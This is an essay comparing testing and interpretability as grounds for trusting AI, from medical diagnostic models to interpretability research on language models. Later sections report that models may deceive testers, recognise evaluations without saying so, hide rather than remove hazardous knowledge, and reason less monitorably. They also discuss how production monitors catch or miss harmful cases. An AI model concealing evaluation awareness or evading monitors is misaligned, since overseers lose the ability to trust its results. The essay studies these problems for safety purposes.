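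London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a good explanation isn't necessarily a good treatment. For example, patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s reasoned that drugs that suppress these heartbeats should save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared such drugs with a placebo, and the patients who took the drugs died more often. The doctors' reasoning was easy to follow, and only the trial showed that it was wrong.

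On this view, a hospital should judge a diagnostic model roughly as it judges a drug, by whether someone has shown that it works for the task at hand. A hospital that has validated a model only on adults' chest X-rays therefore has no grounds for using it on children.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), mainly because they have little confidence in the explanations. Suppose a heat map highlights part of a lung in an X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The map shows which area affected the model's prediction, but not which feature of that area did. It might have been cloudy tissue or the edge of the heart's shadow. A doctor will tend to assume it was the sign she would have used herself. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough validation, including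 on patients from other hospitals, as a more direct way to protect patients. They would keep explanation methods mainly for developers looking for faults in a model as a whole.

*To explain or not to explain?*, an article on systems that advise clinicians, notes that doctors sometimes disagree about the right answer, so no explanation would satisfy all of them, and that they may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that people often use explanations to restore confidence in a model that has become unreliable on new data. That is probably the worst time to rely on explanations, since they may be unreliable too.

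### Why more of the same tests may not help

The case against relying on tests is that they cover only some conditions. A model may succeed in those conditions for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere, and people who don't know the reason can't predict where the model will fail.

Petersen and colleagues list several medical examples. One system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Another, which detected melanoma, was influenced by surgeons' ink marks on the skin.

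Imagine an extreme version of the second system, which calls every marked mole cancerous and every unmarked mole harmless. Developers test it at a clinic where doctors have marked 90% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless moles. Two other clinics then buy it. If each clinic has equal numbers of cancers and harmless moles, the results are as follows:

| Clinic | Cancers detected | Harmless moles cleared | Overall accuracy |
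|---|---|---|---|
| Test clinic | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Clinic that marks every mole | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Clinic that marks no moles | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A million more pictures from the test clinic would only make the 90% estimate more precise. Someone who knew the model was responding to ink could predict both failures without testing anything.

Defenders of validation can reply that better tests also find such problems. Petersen and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that performed poorly outside its original hospital, which is the kind of failure Ghassemi and colleagues want validation to catch. This is a good reply, but testing at another hospital covers only one more set of conditions, and someone has to suspect that the ink matters before testing without it. Petersen and colleagues recommend both testing models on unfamiliar data and using inherently transparent models.

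The comparison with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Doctors can learn something from an aspirin trial about patients who weren't in it because human bodies work in similar ways, and a pen mark on the skin doesn't change how a tablet works. Aspirin also stays the same molecule, while a retrained model may behave quite differently from the one that passed the test. London's argument therefore works best for an unchanged model used on patients who resemble those in the study.

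### The pneumonia model

The most famous example on this side of the debate is the pneumonia model that Lipton describes, which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues tell its history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

In the 1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network did best. Given a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who died and one who survived, it correctly rated the first as higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model.

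Another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of these rules contained the asthma pattern, which arose because hospitals often sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The network had learned from the same records, so it had presumably picked up the pattern too.

The researchers decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. They could have dealt with asthma, which they now knew about, but they were more worried about similar patterns in the network that no readable rule had happened to expose. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the data and found that other serious conditions, including chronic lung disease, also appeared to lower the risk, so the worry was reasonable.

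An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die under the usual care, but 20% would die if hospitals sent them home. The test compares the model's prediction with

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%,

and the model passes if it predicts 5%. But a hospital that is deciding whom to send home needs

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%,

and the old records contain almost nobody from whom to estimate this. The model predicts correctly what happened under the old policy, and becomes dangerous when the hospital uses it to choose a new one.

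Those who agree with London can answer that the hospital should have tested the *use* of the model in a trial, as it would with a drug. A trial could detect the harm, but it might easily miss it. Suppose 1,000 patients are treated as usual and 1,000 according to the model. Each group includes 60 people with asthma, and 10% of the other 940 die in each group.

| | Deaths, asthma patients | Deaths, other patients | All deaths |
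|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 3 | 94 | 97 |
| Care chosen by the model | 12 | 94 | 106 |

A difference of nine deaths in groups this large could easily be due to chance. The jump from 3 to 12 is much more suspicious, but the researchers would see it only if they had thought to count asthma patients separately. Reading the model would have given them a reason to do so.

I think this is the best argument for understanding a model, because it doesn't depend on rejecting tests. Understanding helps people decide what to test. The argument is also consistent with most of what Ghassemi and colleagues wrote, since the useful information came from rules and curves that people could read directly. A heat map or a list of important features might have shown that asthma mattered without making anyone suspicious.

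### Explanations as evidence in a safety case

If understanding a system helps show that it is safe, explanations should have a place in its safety case. Researchers have done more to work out where explanations would fit than to measure whether they improve the result.

In *The role of explainability in assuring safety of machine learning in healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) applied explanation methods to a model that advises when to take patients off a ventilator, and used the results in a safety argument. They concluded that explanations have a valuable role but are not sufficient by themselves to assure safety. An explanation can support the claim that the model makes clinical sense by showing that it relies on measurements that also matter to doctors. It can't show how often the model is wrong, so that part of the argument still needs tests.

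Delseny and colleagues note that a precise and correct explanation would let a certification authority examine how a model works, but that engineers lack methods for proving an explanation correct. An engineer who includes an explanation in a safety case must therefore also argue why the authority should believe it.

Explanations can also help the person who operates a system, and here Delseny and colleagues think the right amount depends on that person's job:

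- **A driver who takes over from an automated car** needs to know what the car can't handle and what to do next. Details of the model's internal logic would be unnecessary and might even slow the driver down.
- **A doctor who reviews a diagnosis** has to understand why the model chose it over the alternatives.
- **An investigator after an accident** needs the cause of the failure and also its scope, meaning the other situations in which the same thing could happen.

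When a conventional program fails, engineers can often trace the faulty instruction and work out when the program uses it. But the makers of a neural network that fails to detect a cyclist at dusk may not know whether the cause was the light, the colour of the bicycle or something else, and they can't be sure that retraining has fixed the problem.

Neither work measured whether assessors who receive explanations approve fewer unsafe systems than assessors who receive only test results. Such an experiment would be more informative than another diagram of where explanations could go.

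### General-purpose models

A ventilator model has one task, while a general-purpose language model has so many uses that its developer can't list every hazard. This makes understanding the model more desirable, but also much harder.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that many of the risks of generative AI come from its opacity. Because developers don't understand what happens inside a model, they can't predict harmful behaviour well or rule it out. He says tests are especially weak against deception, because a model that deceives people may also deceive its testers. Developers can also find ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them, and there may be many.

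Amodei's remedy is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal steps of a neural network. Researchers first looked at individual neurons, the small units that make up the network. Some responded to one thing, such as a wheel, but most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. They later trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that correspond to clearer concepts, or "features". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

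The next step is to find circuits, which connect features. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". This is closer to MYCIN's reasoning traces than anything LIME or Shapley values can provide. But Anthropic had found only a few circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions.

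Amodei's long-term aim is something like a brain scan for models, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems before release. He bet that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike a developer checking a new model, however, those teams knew there was a flaw to find.

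### Nanda's doubts

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he said he did not expect current approaches, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still considers interpretability worth investing in as one of several defences.

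One of his reasons, which a reader quotes in the discussion below the post, is that it's very hard to prove a negative. Finding a circuit for deception would tell researchers something, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule one out.

Another reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part, so nothing unexplained would remain in use. A third replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers had studied. Another objection was that it is too loose to say today's methods let people "understand" a model, since a feature may not mean quite what its label suggests.

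Nanda also complains in the same post that people who point out the flaws of testing a system from outside often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. This seems fair, because showing that tests can miss deception doesn't show that interpretability methods would find it.

Amodei and Nanda agree more than their titles suggest. Amodei wants to use scans together with other methods, and Nanda wants better interpretability tools. They differ on how reliable those tools are likely to become and how much developers should plan to depend on them.

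Since then, both companies' teams have moved towards more modest goals. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he was a convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. A probe is a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise something, such as a harmful request, from a larger model's internal activity. It can work without anyone knowing how the larger model processes the request.

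### Putting internal activity into words

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

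Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning, whose fidelity was already doubtful, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to investigate what caused incidents in which its models did things nobody wanted.

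Translating internal activity into text has turned out to be more tractable than the complete account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool, which works in three steps:

1. The researchers record the model's internal activity at one point as a long list of numbers, *h*.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns *h* into a short text.
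3. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Its attempt is *ĥ*.

Training adjusts both copies to minimize the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. The reconstructor can't recover important information that the text leaves out, so the verbalizer learns to write informative descriptions.

The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so a sentence could help the reconstructor and still mislead a person. For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

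When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results are like those from the clinic with the ink marks, and more tests of the same kind won't help. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports that an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

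Looking inside a model can also show that a reassuring test result was misleading. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the neurons of models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Such a model does badly on questions about the subject, so a developer who relied on those questions alone could reasonably conclude that the knowledge was gone.

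They also used neurons to detect harmful text, but the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When people already know how to label a harm, training a detector still tends to work better than choosing parts of the model whose meaning someone has worked out.

According to Lindsey, tools that turn internal activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how useful such a monitor could be and why it would still need support. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tasks. In 10 million tasks, there will be:

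- 100 harmful cases, of which the monitor catches 90 and misses 10
- about 100,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each harmful case it catches

The company could pass every alarm to a slower, more careful check, which would need to examine only 1% of the tasks. But if the monitor were the only defence, the company would have to choose between stopping 100,000 harmless tasks and ignoring most of the alarms. The ten missed cases would go ahead either way.

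Cammarata is more optimistic about reaching a complete account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In one much-studied image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about single neurons, researchers would still have to explain how billions of them work together.

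### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Several of these disputes are about facts, and research could settle them. Cammarata and Lindsey can't both be right about how hard it is to obtain a full account. Amodei's prediction of a scan within ten years can be checked when that time is up. Nanda's layered approach, like the carmaker's redundant detectors, depends on the layers failing in different cases. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults and counting how many get past a monitor of internal activity, a monitor of the written output, and both.

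Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a hospital and its critics agree that a diagnostic model has a 95% chance of being sound and saving 10 lives a year, and a 5% chance of having a hidden flaw and causing 50 deaths a year. On average, it would save a net 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7 lives a year. London's argument supports using it, as doctors would use a drug with that record. A critic could object that the 50 deaths might all fall on one group, such as people with asthma, and want the flaw ruled out first. More accurate estimates wouldn't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about which risks a hospital may impose on its patients.

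London and Amodei also disagree less than it seems, because they have different systems in mind. A hospital can restrict a diagnostic model to one task, compare it with its own doctors and withdraw it if patients do worse. Amodei is writing about systems that would be central to the economy and national security and could act with great autonomy. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Someone could share this judgement about how much assurance is enough and still expect interpretability to fail. They would then have to conclude that developers should hold back the most powerful systems. Nanda instead holds that developers should combine imperfect defences and get as much reliability from them as they can.
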